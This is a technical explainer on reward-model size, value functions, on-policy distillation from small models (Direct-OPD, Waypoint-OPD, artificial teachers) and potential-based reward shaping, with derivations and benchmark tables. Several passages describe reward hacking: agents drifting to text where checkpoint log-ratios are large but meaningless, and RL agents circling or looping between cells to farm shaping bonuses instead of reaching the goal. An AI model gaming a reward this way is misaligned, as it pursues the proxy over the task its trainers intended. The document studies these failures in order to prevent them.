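OpenAI stored each weight in two bytes, so the weights alone take 724 gigabytes with small scorers and 1,400 with large ones. Networks being trained need more memory, because the training program also keeps a more precise copy of each weight, its gradient and two running averages for the optimiser. In common number formats, this comes to about 16 bytes per parameter, compared with 2 for a frozen network. That brings the total to about 3.3 terabytes with small scorers and 6.3 terabytes with large ones, not counting the memory needed to process the text.

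Almost 90% of that difference comes from the value function. GRPO has no value function, so the same estimate for it is 3.2 terabytes with a 6-billion-parameter reward model and 3.5 terabytes with a 175-billion-parameter one. Saving memory was therefore a strong reason for OpenAI to use a small reward model in 2022, but it is a much weaker reason for anyone who uses GRPO. A small reward model still needs far less compute to score each answer.

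Trainers who want to keep the value function can shrink it separately. *Tulu 3* (2024) describes training a 405-billion-parameter agent on mathematics problems with automatically checked answers. To save compute on a run that already occupied 256 GPUs, the team used a value function of only 8 billion parameters. They suggested that later work try larger value functions or switch to GRPO.

There seems to be a lower limit on the size of the smaller network. In *Asymmetric Proximal Policy Optimization*, Liu, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) paired agents with smaller value functions on mathematics problems. A single value function with 1.7 billion parameters could guide an 8-billion-parameter agent but not a 14-billion-parameter one. The larger agent needed either a 4-billion-parameter value function or two with 1.7 billion parameters, each trained on different answers. Using two small value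 functions cut peak memory by about 20% compared with using one as large as the agent. However, results improved steadily with larger value functions, and Liu and colleagues recommend using the largest that fits in memory.

More information can make up for a smaller network. In Liang, Tang and colleagues (2026), *Privy to the Foil*, the value function reads two other attempts at the same problem alongside the one it is judging, usually one marked correct and one marked wrong. The agent never sees them. The table gives average accuracy on five sets of competition problems:

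| Agent | Ordinary PPO, value function as large as the agent | With marked attempts, same size | With marked attempts, smaller value function |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 43.5% | 50.3% | 47.8% (0.6B) |
| 8B | 47.9% | 51.6% | 49.9% (1.7B) |

Shrinking the value function by about 80% or more lowered the smaller agent's score by 2.5 points and the larger agent's by 1.7, but both still beat ordinary PPO. When Liang and colleagues kept the extra attempts but removed the marks, the 4-billion-parameter agent's score fell by 6.2 points, even with the large value function.

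One network can also supply both the reward and the value estimates. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* describes a reward model whose scores for unfinished answers are good enough to use as value estimates without further training. Using the frozen model for both purposes reduced peak memory by 27% and the time per training step by 19%, and the trained agent earned similar scores.

### Small reward models since 2025

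Reward models with fewer than 10 billion parameters have improved a great deal since InstructGPT. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2025) introduced eight open models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, trained on 26 million comparisons. The table below compares five of them with INF-ORM, the best earlier open model in the paper's tests. The first column of scores averages seven benchmarks, including RewardBench v2. That benchmark's "ties" questions have several correct answers, which should all get similar scores, higher than the wrong ones.

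| Reward model | Average of seven benchmarks | RewardBench v2 | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2, 0.6B (Qwen3) | 70.9 | 61.3 | 34.0 |
| Skywork-V2, 1.7B (Qwen3) | 75.2 | 68.3 | 48.7 |
| Skywork-V2, 4B (Qwen3) | 77.8 | 75.5 | 67.4 |
| Skywork-V2, 8B (Qwen3) | 79.3 | 78.2 | 72.9 |
| Skywork-V2, 8B (Llama 3.1) | 85.8 | 84.1 | 81.2 |
| INF-ORM, 70B (Llama 3.1) | 73.8 | 76.5 | 86.2 |

On average, the 1.7-billion-parameter model beat one about 40 times its size. The two 8-billion-parameter models were trained on the same comparisons but started from different language models, and their scores differed by 6.5 points. That difference is larger than the gain from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters within the Qwen3 family.

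The smallest models do much worse on ties, where more than one answer is correct. This could matter in training, because if two correct answers get different scores, the agent learns to prefer one of them for no good reason. The 0.6-billion-parameter model also scored only 58.2 on factual questions, against 74.1 for INF-ORM. A small network can store fewer facts, so it can't reliably reward an agent for correct answers that depend on facts the network lacks.

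Liu, Zeng and colleagues attribute their results largely to the quality of the comparisons. In an early version of the project, 290,000 carefully selected comparisons were enough for an 8-billion-parameter model to outperform the best earlier 70-billion-parameter one. Adding 12 million unselected comparisons did not improve on the first model they had trained. Labels raised the average benchmark score by 0.4 points when annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers, and by 3.2 points when they also had written guidelines, search engines and other AI models to help them check. A team with a fixed budget may therefore gain more from better labels than from a larger network.

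The team trained for one epoch, as OpenAI had, and used very large batches of 10,240 comparisons, which saved about 35% of the training compute without changing the result. They left out networks above 8 billion parameters because of the cost of training and running them, although they accept that larger ones do better.

Changing the reward model's input can also help. *PIRA* (Xue, 2025) starts each input, a prompt and an answer, with an instruction to evaluate the answer. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, this alone raised accuracy from 64.3% to 73.0% on one dataset and from 67.2% to 69.2% on another. The full method also averages scores over six differently worded instructions. With it, a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 66.1% across six datasets, compared with 63.5% for a 7-billion-parameter model without it. But running the small model six times per answer takes more compute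 than running the larger one once, so the small model saves only memory here.

Xue trained for two epochs, which would have ruined InstructGPT's reward model. One likely reason it didn't ruin his is that he left most of the network's weights fixed and trained only small added matrices and the scoring layer. The scoring layer, which starts from random numbers, had a learning rate 500 times that of the added matrices.

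Results from training runs are stronger evidence of a reward model's quality than accuracy scores. In *CE-RM* (2026), a reward model with 4 billion parameters trained an 8-billion-parameter agent for 250 steps of GRPO. The agent did clearly better than one trained on scores from CompassJudger, a general-purpose judge with 32 billion parameters.

In *Each Prompt Matters*, the Shopee LLM Team (2025), from the Southeast Asian online marketplace Shopee, trained an agent described only as "hundred-billion-scale" in parameter count. When no program could check the agent's answer, an 8-billion-parameter generative reward model judged it. A generative reward model is a language model that writes out its verdict instead of producing a score from an added layer. Shopee's model compared the answer with a reference answer and, after some reasoning, chose "better", "similar" or "worse". The agent received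 a reward of 1 for "better" or "similar" and 0 for "worse".

Shopee's previous reward model had 8 billion parameters and was based on Skywork-V2. On the company's own test data, it was right 64.3% of the time, compared with 83.8% for the new model. On ties, the old model was right 51.2% of the time and the new one 98.8%. The new model's training data included 19,000 comparisons from online shopping and 6,000 examples of ties, so the improvement may come as much from the data as from the written reasoning. The results do show that a model from a family that tops public benchmarks can still do poorly on a company's own tasks.

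### What a larger reward model adds

The best evidence for large reward models comes from story writing. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to imitate a 32-billion-parameter gold reward model. The agent wrote two stories for each prompt, a judge picked the better one, and training made the chosen story more likely relative to the rejected one. This method is called online direct preference optimisation (online DPO). The researchers then used the gold reward model to compare stories from different agents and converted the results into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players.

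A 4-billion-parameter agent's rating, averaged over its five best checkpoints, was 1467 with a 4-billion-parameter judge, 1513 with an 8-billion-parameter judge, and 1630 with a 14-billion-parameter judge. The rating kept rising well after the judge was larger than the agent. An 8-billion-parameter agent with the 4-billion-parameter judge reached 1645, so making the judge 3.5 times as large helped nearly as much as doubling the size of the agent. Across all runs with this type of judge, each doubling of the judge's size went with a gain of about 136 points. On the usual Elo scale, a gap of that size means the higher-rated agent's story would win about 69% of the gold reward model's comparisons.

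OpenAI had found no such benefit from a larger reward model, possibly because InstructGPT's contractors often disagreed, so a larger network had little more to learn from their choices. A single gold reward model gives far more consistent labels, and a larger network can keep getting closer to it.

That would also make the gains from size look larger than they are for human readers. The gold reward model was trained on Reddit votes and agreed with them 79% of the time on human-written stories, but nobody checked its ratings of the agents' stories against human opinion. In one of the highly rated runs, 94% of the agent's stories began with the same line, which few readers would consider good writing. The ratings also come from single runs within one family of models. Even so, the differences are large, and larger reward models tend to allow more training before overoptimisation begins.

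The extra compute may also add little to training time. In Shopee's run, generating the agent's answers took most of the time. Scoring each answer as soon as it was finished, instead of waiting for the whole batch, shortened the scoring stage by about 85% but made the whole run only about 1% faster. Scoring was evidently not much of a bottleneck, so a somewhat larger judge would probably not have slowed the run greatly. The case for a small judge is stronger when answers are short, because scoring then takes a larger share of the time, or when memory is the main constraint.

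### Choosing between candidates

A more accurate reward model does not always train a better agent, and Raychev and colleagues found that this also holds for generative reward models. They trained one set of judges to reason in writing before giving a verdict and another to give the verdict immediately. The reasoning judges were more accurate at every size, but in seven of eight matched comparisons, the agent reached a higher peak rating with the judge that answered immediately. The two sets of judges were also trained by different methods, so the reasoning itself may not have caused the agents' lower ratings.

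They also found that a judge can become more accurate during a single training run yet train a worse agent. A reasoning judge with 4 billion parameters was 79.2% accurate after 250 steps and 82.3% after 300, but the 250-step version trained the better agent. Public benchmarks are no more reliable as a guide. Liu, Zeng and colleagues found that reward models that improved from about 80 to over 90 on the original RewardBench often did no better on newer tests.

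A short trial run with each candidate is more informative, provided that something other than the candidate scores the result, but the outcome can depend on the trial's length. An agent trained by the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge peaked at a rating of 803 but had fallen to 501 by step 460. By then, an agent trained by the same language model without judge training had reached 542. A trial that ended near the peak would have favoured the trained judge instead.

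## Using what a small model learned as the reward

Training a reward model takes thousands of comparisons that someone has to judge. A team that has already trained a small model with reinforcement learning can get a reward without this work. Direct On-Policy Distillation (Direct-OPD), which Feng and colleagues introduced in July 2026, derives the reward from the small model's checkpoints before and after that training and uses it to train a larger agent. Only the small model has to go through the slow process of writing long attempts at hard problems for a program to check.

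### Imitating a weaker teacher

A simpler way to pass on the small model's skill is to have the large agent imitate it. In ordinary on-policy distillation, the agent writes an answer, and a frozen teacher computes its own probability for every token. The agent's reward for token y_t is

$$\log \pi_{\mathrm{teacher}}(y_t \mid s_t) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)$$

If the agent gives a token a probability of 0.8 and the teacher gives it 0.4, the reward is −0.69 and the token becomes less likely. Averaged over the agent's own choices, this reward equals minus the KL divergence between agent and teacher. This average is never positive, and it is zero only when the agent matches the teacher exactly, which is a good outcome if the teacher is the better model.

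Feng and colleagues trained an agent to imitate a smaller, weaker teacher. The agent, R1-Distill-7B, initially solved 56.7% of the problems in AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition. The teacher, JustRL-1.5B, had been through extensive reinforcement learning but solved only 51.3%. Imitating it lowered the agent's score to about 50%. The teacher's probabilities reflect what it learned from reinforcement learning and the limits of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and imitation transfers both.

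Research on weak-to-strong generalization examines whether a strong model can learn from a weaker supervisor and surpass it. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI posed the question in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) and showed that it can. Imitation sometimes produces this result too. In *Scaling properties of same-family on-policy distillation* (2026), Bao, Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on school and competition mathematics. Whenever the teacher was smaller than the agent, the agent's best checkpoint beat the teacher. With a 0.5-billion-parameter teacher that scored 39.8%, a 14-billion-parameter agent rose from roughly 70% to a peak of 77.7%.

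However, these are peak accuracies. With the smallest teachers, accuracy rose at first and then clearly fell as training continued. Imitating a weaker teacher can therefore help for a while, but trainers need some measure of the true reward to know when to stop.

The source of the text the agent learns from also matters. When Bao and colleagues first trained the 14-billion-parameter agent for one epoch on answers written by the smallest teacher, its accuracy dropped by 32 points, almost to the teacher's level. Even after on-policy distillation, the agent's peak accuracy was 19.4 points lower than it was without this first stage.

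### Recovering the reward from two checkpoints

Direct-OPD avoids copying the small model's limits by comparing the small model with itself. Its reward is the policy shift, the log-ratio of the small model's probabilities after and before reinforcement learning. To see why this should act as a reward, start with the small model's own training. Suppose that it maximised the usual objective, a reward r minus a KL penalty of strength β for moving away from its starting policy, π_before. Now define a policy that multiplies each starting probability by an exponential of the reward:

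$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{before}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{before}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Dividing by Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{before}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

With this expression in place of r, the objective for a prompt x simplifies to

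$$\beta \log Z(x) - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term does not depend on π. The KL divergence is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise, so π* is the best possible policy. If the small model's training reached it, then π_after is π*, and the policy shift is

$$\Delta(y \mid x) = \log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{after}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{before}}(y \mid x)} = \frac{1}{\beta}\, r(x,y) - \log Z(x)$$

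This is the original reward on a different scale, minus a constant for each prompt. The constant doesn't affect training, as with a reward model's scores, and trainers can account for the scale when they choose the agent's own KL coefficient.

Direct preference optimisation uses the same identity to train a model on preferences without a separate reward model. *Weak-to-Strong Preference Optimization* (Zhu, He and colleagues, 2024) applies it across model sizes, using the implicit reward of a weak, aligned model to steer a stronger one. Direct-OPD does the same with reinforcement learning on problems that a program can check.

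The large agent then maximises the policy shift, with a KL penalty of strength α for moving away from its own starting point, π_ref. The algebra is the same as before, so the agent's best policy is

$$\pi(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x) \left(\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{after}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{before}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\alpha} \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/(\alpha\beta)}$$

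It is the policy that the agent would reach by training on the small model's original reward with a KL coefficient of αβ.

### A worked example

Suppose there are only two possible next tokens. Reinforcement learning raised the small model's probability for the first from 0.10 to 0.30 and lowered its probability for the second from 0.90 to 0.70. The rewards are then log(0.30/0.10), or 1.10, and log(0.70/0.90), or −0.25.

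A larger agent starts with probabilities of 0.20 and 0.80 for two tokens, and α is 1. Its best policy multiplies each probability by the small model's ratio for that token, which gives 0.20 × 3 = 0.60 and 0.80 × 0.78 = 0.62. Dividing each by their sum gives final probabilities of 0.49 and 0.51. Imitating the small model would raise the first token's probability only to 0.30, the small model's own probability.

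The difference is clearer if the agent was already better than the small model. An agent that starts at 0.60 for the first token ends at 0.85 with the policy shift, whereas imitation would lower it to 0.30.

The difference of 1.35 between the two token rewards also reflects the original reward. If the small model had earned 1 for the first token and 0 for the second, with β at 0.74, its best policy would have given the first token a probability of 0.30, which is the probability it learned. A larger reward with a proportionally larger β would have produced the same shift, so the two checkpoints alone don't determine the scale. The scale still affects the result. For the agent that starts at 0.20, halving α to 0.5 raises the final probability from 0.49 to 0.79, and doubling α to 2 lowers it to 0.33.

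Real training does not meet the assumptions of the derivation. When Feng and colleagues trained their own small models, they set the KL coefficient β to zero. Without a penalty, r/β is undefined, and the best policy would give only the highest-scoring answers. Training stops long before the policy reaches that optimum, so the shift still favours answers that earned reward. But the exact identity no longer holds, so the evidence that the method works has to come from experiments.

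### How the training runs

In the experiments, the agent writes four answers to each mathematics problem, and the training program cuts each one off at 2,048 tokens. At every position, the program takes the 16 tokens with the highest probability under the agent and looks up their probabilities under both small checkpoints. The reward for each token is its log-ratio, weighted by the agent's probability for it. Scoring 16 candidates instead of only the token the agent sampled makes the update less noisy. A run takes 300 steps and uses no verifier. All the models have to split text into the same tokens, because the method compares probabilities token by token.

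Each token receives credit only for its own log-ratio, as if the discount factor γ were 0. The derivation covers whole answers, where a token could also earn credit for leading to well-rewarded text later. Ignoring this later credit is another approximation, though a common one in on-policy distillation.

### Results on competition mathematics

Feng and colleagues used two pairs of public checkpoints. The table gives the percentage of problems solved before and after Direct-OPD, averaged over 32 attempts per problem. The small model's scores after reinforcement learning are in brackets.

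| Small model | Agent | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| JustRL-1.5B (51.3, 37.5) | Qwen3-1.7B | 48.3 → 58.3 | 36.8 → 43.2 |
| JustRL-1.5B | Qwen3-4B | 72.5 → 77.6 | 65.6 → 68.8 |
| JustRL-1.5B | R1-Distill-7B | 56.7 → 63.1 | 40.5 → 48.8 |
| QuestA-1.5B (72.5, 62.3) | Qwen3-1.7B | 48.3 → 59.0 | 36.8 → 43.1 |
| QuestA-1.5B | R1-Distill-7B | 56.3 → 61.2 | 39.5 → 44.0 |

Every agent improved, including Qwen3-4B, which started 21 points above JustRL on AIME 2024. QuestA is a far stronger model than JustRL but did not produce clearly larger gains. It had gained less from its own reinforcement learning, about 11 points on AIME 2024 compared with JustRL's 23. This fits the idea that the reward comes from what training changed in the small model rather than from how good that model is.

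Comparing the agents' most likely tokens with the small model's also supports this. If the agents were imitating the small model, the overlap should grow during training. It grew with R1-Distill-7B and JustRL, which belong to the same family, but in the pairings across families it stayed low while accuracy rose.

Feng and colleagues also tested whether transferring from a small model works better than training the large one directly. They trained R1-Distill-7B with reinforcement learning for up to 1,500 steps. They also trained R1-Distill-1.5B for the same number of steps and transferred the shift from each saved checkpoint to R1-Distill-7B. The checkpoint from step 300 gave a weaker signal, but from step 600 onward, the transferred agents scored higher on AIME 2025 than the directly trained agent did after a similar amount of time.

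For the full 1,500 steps, direct training took about 320 hours on 32 A100 GPUs. The small model took about 160 hours on the same number of GPUs, and the transfer added about 4 hours on 8. The first agent therefore took roughly 5,150 GPU-hours instead of 10,240, a saving of about half. Each additional agent needs only the 32 GPU-hours of the transfer. Feng and colleagues point out that Qwen3-1.7B improved about as much in 4 hours on 8 GPUs as another project had achieved in at least a week on 32. That comparison leaves out the compute used for the reinforcement learning that produced JustRL.

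The gains look smaller on new problems. *Not Every Token Is Worth Distilling* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reran Direct-OPD with both small-model pairs and four agents. It used AIME 2024 and 2025 only to choose the best checkpoint, then tested that checkpoint on 93 problems from competitions held after the agents' release. The gains ranged from 0.0 to 5.2 points. Qwen3-1.7B gained more than 5 points from either pair, but Qwen3-8B gained only 1.1 from JustRL and nothing from QuestA. On the AIME problems, Qwen3-4B's accuracy with JustRL repeatedly peaked and then dropped, and by step 300 it was below its starting level.

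### Where the signal fails

A log-ratio measures relative change, so it can be large even for a token that has a tiny probability under both checkpoints. If reinforcement learning raised a token's probability from 0.000001 to 0.0001, the token's reward is log 100, or about 4.6. The first token in the worked example rose from 0.10 to 0.30, and its reward was only 1.1. The small model's training may have done nothing to encourage the rare token in particular, since tiny probabilities can shift a hundredfold as a side effect of other changes.

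This does little harm as long as the agent also gives the token a low probability, because the update weights each reward by that probability. It becomes dangerous when the agent favours text that the small model would hardly ever write. The small model's predictions of the next token are then uninformative, but the log-ratio still produces a reward. Zhao and colleagues prove that the probability both checkpoints give to all of the agent's candidate tokens can shrink toward zero without changing the reward or the update.

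In one reported case, the small model's training cut the probability of the token "5" from 0.12 to 0.00002. The log-ratio there is −8.7, the largest in magnitude among the answer's 8,192 positions, although only 12% of the probability moved. At another position, more probability moved but the log-ratio was smaller in magnitude.

A weak KL penalty lets the agent drift toward such text, while a strong one prevents it from following the shift at all. The best fixed coefficient varied across pairings of small model and agent, as expected from the derivation, because the size of the log-ratios depends on how the small model was trained.

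Long answers cause a similar problem. After 40 training steps, Qwen3-1.7B averaged 48.8% on AIME 2024 and 2025 when training answers were limited to 2,048 tokens, but 45.6% when the limit was about 6,000. The agent trained on longer answers had moved further in the direction of the policy shift, so it had learned more from the reward but solved fewer problems. Feng and colleagues suggest that late in a long answer, the text is increasingly unlike anything the small model would write, which makes the log-ratios large but unreliable.

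Training on shortened answers also affected the agent's predictions later in an answer. Feng and colleagues took 64 long answers and measured how closely the agent's likely next tokens matched the policy shift. The agent trained on answers cut off at 2,048 tokens matched it more closely than the untrained agent did across about 16,000 positions.

### Adjusting the KL penalty during training

Because no fixed coefficient suits every pairing, Feng and colleagues adjust α after each batch. They compute r̄, the average reward over all positions and candidate tokens, weighted by the agent's probabilities, and set

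$$\alpha_{\mathrm{new}} = \mathrm{clip}\big(\alpha \,(1 + 0.01 \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\bar r)),\; 0.5,\; 2.5\big)$$

If the average reward is positive, α rises by 1%, which holds the agent closer to its starting point. If it is negative, α falls by 1%, which leaves the agent freer to abandon tokens that the small model learned to avoid. The clip keeps α between 0.5 and 2.5. Starting from 1, α reaches the upper limit after about 92 consecutive batches with positive average reward.

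The rule tightens the penalty when the agent is earning a high reward, since a larger reward did not reliably go with better accuracy. In some pairings the run with the highest reward was among the most accurate, and in others it did worse. A persistently high average can mean that the agent has drifted to text on which the two checkpoints differ strongly because neither would have generated it. The rule steers the average toward zero, where individual tokens still earn positive and negative rewards but the agent cannot gain reward by drifting in one direction.

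The drawback is that training changes the agent less. In the worked example, the average reward is positive whenever the agent gives the first token more than about 19% of the time. If every position looked like that, α would rise to 2.5, and the agent would end at 0.30, which happens to be where imitation would have stopped, instead of 0.49.

Other researchers have tried to remove the unreliable rewards instead. Zhao and colleagues keep only the 10% of positions in each answer where the two checkpoints differ most. They measure the difference with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of the KL divergence that accounts for how much probability has moved. It is about 0.03 for the worked example and about 0.00003 for the rare token whose reward was 4.6.

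Over eight pairings, this raised average accuracy on the 93 new problems from 46.4% to 47.3%. The gain is small but statistically significant, and it needs no extra computation by the small models. In a separate experiment, Qwen3-1.7B did as well when trained on a random 10% of positions as on all of them, and better when trained on the 10% with the highest divergence. Training only on the positions with the lowest divergence made it worse than before training, and with the two lowest tenths its accuracy eventually collapsed.

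*Waypoint-OPD* uses a third checkpoint, saved halfway through the small model's training, to check whether the early and late changes agree. For example, training may first raise a token's probability relative to other tokens and later reverse only part of that increase, which leaves the overall change positive. At each position, the method compares the early and late changes across the agent's 16 most likely tokens. It shrinks the reward if the changes only partly agree and removes it if they point in opposite directions.

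The experiments used a 4-billion-parameter small model and larger agents than those of Feng and colleagues. Scores are averages over seven sets of competition problems, on which the small model scored 56.1% after its reinforcement learning:

| Agent | Before training | Imitation | Direct-OPD | Waypoint-OPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 26.0 | 51.0 | 54.0 | 56.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 27.3 | 56.2 | 57.6 | 59.2 |
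| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 28.0 | 51.2 | 56.0 | 57.9 |

Imitation raised all three agents' scores by more than 20 points, because here the small model was much better than the agents were at the start. The policy shift still beat imitation, by 1.4 to 4.7 points without the third checkpoint and by 3.0 to 6.6 points with it.

### Building a better teacher out of small models

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation*, reached nearly the same method from a different direction. They keep ordinary imitation but replace the weak teacher with an artificial one, built from logits, the raw scores that a softmax turns into probabilities. The artificial teacher takes the logits z_ref of the agent's frozen starting copy and adds the difference between the small model's logits after and before training:

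$$\pi_{\mathrm{teacher}} = \mathrm{softmax}\big(z_{\mathrm{ref}} + \lambda\,(z_{\mathrm{after}} - z_{\mathrm{before}})\big)$$

The agent then imitates this teacher on its own answers. Adding logits amounts to multiplying probabilities, so the teacher's probabilities are proportional to

$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \left(\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{after}}}{\pi_{\mathrm{before}}}\right)^{\lambda}$$

At each token, this teacher is the best policy under Direct-OPD when λ equals 1/α. In the worked example, where λ is 1, the teacher gives the first token a probability of 0.49. Direct-OPD uses a reward to push the agent toward that value and a penalty to hold it back, while Yu and colleagues compute the value first and then train the agent to match it.

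*Proxy OPD* (2026) describes an earlier method, proxy-tuning, that adds the same kind of logit difference each time the large model generates a token, without changing the large model's weights. The small models therefore have to run for every answer. If the agent is trained to match the combined probabilities instead, the small models can be discarded afterwards.

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with several kinds of small-model pairs. The table gives its average scores on four sets of mathematics problems and three sets of programming tasks:

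| Training | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.0 | 57.6 |
| Imitation of a 4B model after reinforcement learning | 46.5 | 58.7 |
| The 4B model after minus before reinforcement learning | 51.8 | 60.9 |
| An ordinary 4B model minus a 0.6B model | 23.0 | 58.8 |
| A 4B model with a correct hint minus the same model with a wrong hint | 18.4 | 58.7 |

In mathematics, the agent overtook the 4-billion-parameter model it had learned from, which scored 48.8%. That model was smaller than the agent, but it scored higher than the agent's starting 17.0%. The last two rows are a stricter test of learning from weaker models. The ordinary 4-billion-parameter model scored 14.9% and the 0.6-billion-parameter model 1.7%, yet using the difference between them as the reward raised the agent's score by 6 points. Replacing the 0.6-billion-parameter model with a 1.7-billion-parameter one reduced the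 gain to 4.7 points, perhaps because the two models then differed less.

The difference between the two models in each pair reflects whatever larger models do differently from smaller ones, which on these tasks was mostly an improvement. It does not reflect a reward, because these pairs involve no new reinforcement learning.

The strength λ needed some tuning. At a low value, the artificial teacher barely differed from the agent, and the agent learned less than it did from imitation. Performance declined on most tests when the value was high. Yu and colleagues used 1.0 for mathematics and 0.75 for code. Each training step took 20% longer than in ordinary imitation because three frozen models, rather than one, had to score every answer.

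The agent's score on IFBench, a test of following instructions, also changed after training on mathematics. Imitating the small model lowered it from 26.3 to 25.9, close to the small model's 26.0, while the artificial teacher raised it to 27.0. The differences are small, but their direction is what one would expect if imitation transfers a small model's weaknesses.

Because logit differences can be added, one agent can learn from several small models. Yu and colleagues trained separate 4-billion-parameter models for mathematics and code and chose the matching one for each problem. The agent scored 52.1% in mathematics and 61.1% in code, about as well as two agents that each specialised in one subject. *Learning beyond Teacher* (2026) found that comparing a teacher with an earlier version of itself can also help when distilling a large model into a smaller one.

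### Comparisons with direct training

The strongest evidence for Direct-OPD comes from the researchers who proposed it and from others who built on it. Bao and colleagues ran a broader comparison of the policy shift and imitation, using 17 pairings of small and large Qwen2.5 models. The policy shift gave a larger peak gain in 12 of them, including nine of the ten in which the teacher was smaller than the agent. With the 0.5-billion-parameter teacher, it added two to four points to the agent's peak accuracy. With larger teachers, the two methods were within about a point of each other.

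Unlike Feng and colleagues, Bao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on the large agent always beat learning from a smaller model. Their problems were easier, so the large agent may have had less trouble producing correct answers to reinforce. On this evidence, the reason to use a small model is to save compute when several agents need the same skill. Bao and colleagues ran each pairing only once and kept answers under 2,048 tokens.

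Passing the policy shift through a chain of increasingly large models did not help. Burns and colleagues had found that on chess puzzles, passing a skill through such a chain could work better than going straight from the smallest model to the largest. Bao and colleagues tried this with models of 0.5, 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. The 14-billion-parameter agent peaked at 79.4%, compared with 79.9% when it learned directly from the smallest model.

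A less favourable result comes from Park, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation*, whose own method keeps the verifier's reward and uses the policy shift only to speed up learning. They transferred skills from 4-billion-parameter models to 8-billion-parameter agents on competition mathematics, logic puzzles and text manipulation. Averaged over the three tasks and over five checkpoints during training, the scores were:

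| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Agent before training | 13.2 |
| Direct-OPD | 37.8 |
| Direct reinforcement learning | 45.4 |
| Imitation | 45.7 |
| Artificial teacher of Yu and colleagues | 49.2 |

Direct-OPD came last among these methods, 11 points behind the artificial teacher, even though the two have the same target policy when their strengths match. The gap may come from the training settings, which Park and colleagues took from the original papers. Direct-OPD uses answers of up to 2,048 tokens, while the artificial teacher allows 16,384 and uses a learning rate twice as high. Averaging over checkpoints also favours methods that learn quickly. Still, Direct-OPD's best KL coefficient and answer length change from one pairing to the next, so it is likely to do worse when other people apply it to new tasks with the published settings.

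The risk is greater for agents that use tools over many turns. In *Agentic On-Policy Distillation Implicitly Reshapes LLMs' ReAct Patterns* (2026), a variant of the policy-shift reward reduced accuracy to 0% on two benchmarks for such agents after 20 updates.

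## Adding the small network's signal without changing the goal

Direct-OPD replaces the true reward with a small model's policy shift, so the agent learns whatever the shift happens to favour. Trainers who can measure the true reward, even if the agent rarely receives it, can avoid that risk by keeping it as the goal and using the small network only to help the agent reach it sooner. The obvious way is to add the small network's score to the true reward as a bonus, but if the bonus is poorly designed, the agent can learn to pursue it instead of the true reward.

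### A bonus the agent can collect forever

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. At first they rewarded it for riding toward the goal and did not penalise it for riding away. The agent learned to ride in circles, since it was rewarded for the part of each circle that headed toward the goal and not penalised for the rest.

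Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, measured the same effect on a grid of 9 by 9 cells. Their agent had to reach the opposite corner through the only opening in a wall or in a strip of lava. Arriving paid at most 1. In one version, every step that reduced the straight-line distance to the goal also earned a bonus, and these bonuses added up to about 1 on the way there. Moving back and forth between two neighbouring cells takes six actions, including the turns, and earns up to 0.118 each time. With a discount factor of 0.99, doing this forever is worth up to

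$$\frac{0.118}{1 - 0.99^6} \approx 2.0$$

That is about as much as the agent gets for going to the goal, and it is much easier to discover. In 20 runs with this bonus, no agent learned the task. After training, the agents went in loops until time ran out in almost every episode.

### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, worked out which bonuses are safe. Their method gives every state s a number, the potential Φ(s), and pays the agent for the change in potential when it moves from s to the next state s′:

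$$F(s, s') = \gamma \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

A step toward a state with higher potential earns a bonus, and the step back costs about the same amount. Over an episode that runs from s₀ to s_T, the discounted bonuses add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \big[\gamma \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

Every potential between the start and the end appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the two ends remain. If the episode ends in a terminal state, such as the goal or the lava, and the trainers set the potential to zero there, the sum is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. The bonuses therefore lower the return of every policy by the same amount, so the best policy is the same with or without them. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the same holds for episodes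 that never end if the potential is bounded, because γ^T shrinks to zero.

Ng and colleagues also proved that, unless the trainers know more about the environment, no other bonus for moving between states is guaranteed to preserve the best policy, apart from rescaling the original reward. The potential can be any function of the state, including the output of a small neural network, so the network can't change the goal however inaccurate it is.

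### A small agent's value function as the potential

A particularly good potential is the optimal value function, which gives the return the best policy would get from each state. A small agent that has already learned the task has an estimate of this function. A grid with two rows can illustrate how the estimate affects a larger agent. The top row has cells A, B and C, and the bottom row has D, E and the goal, which is directly below C. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, and γ is 0.9.

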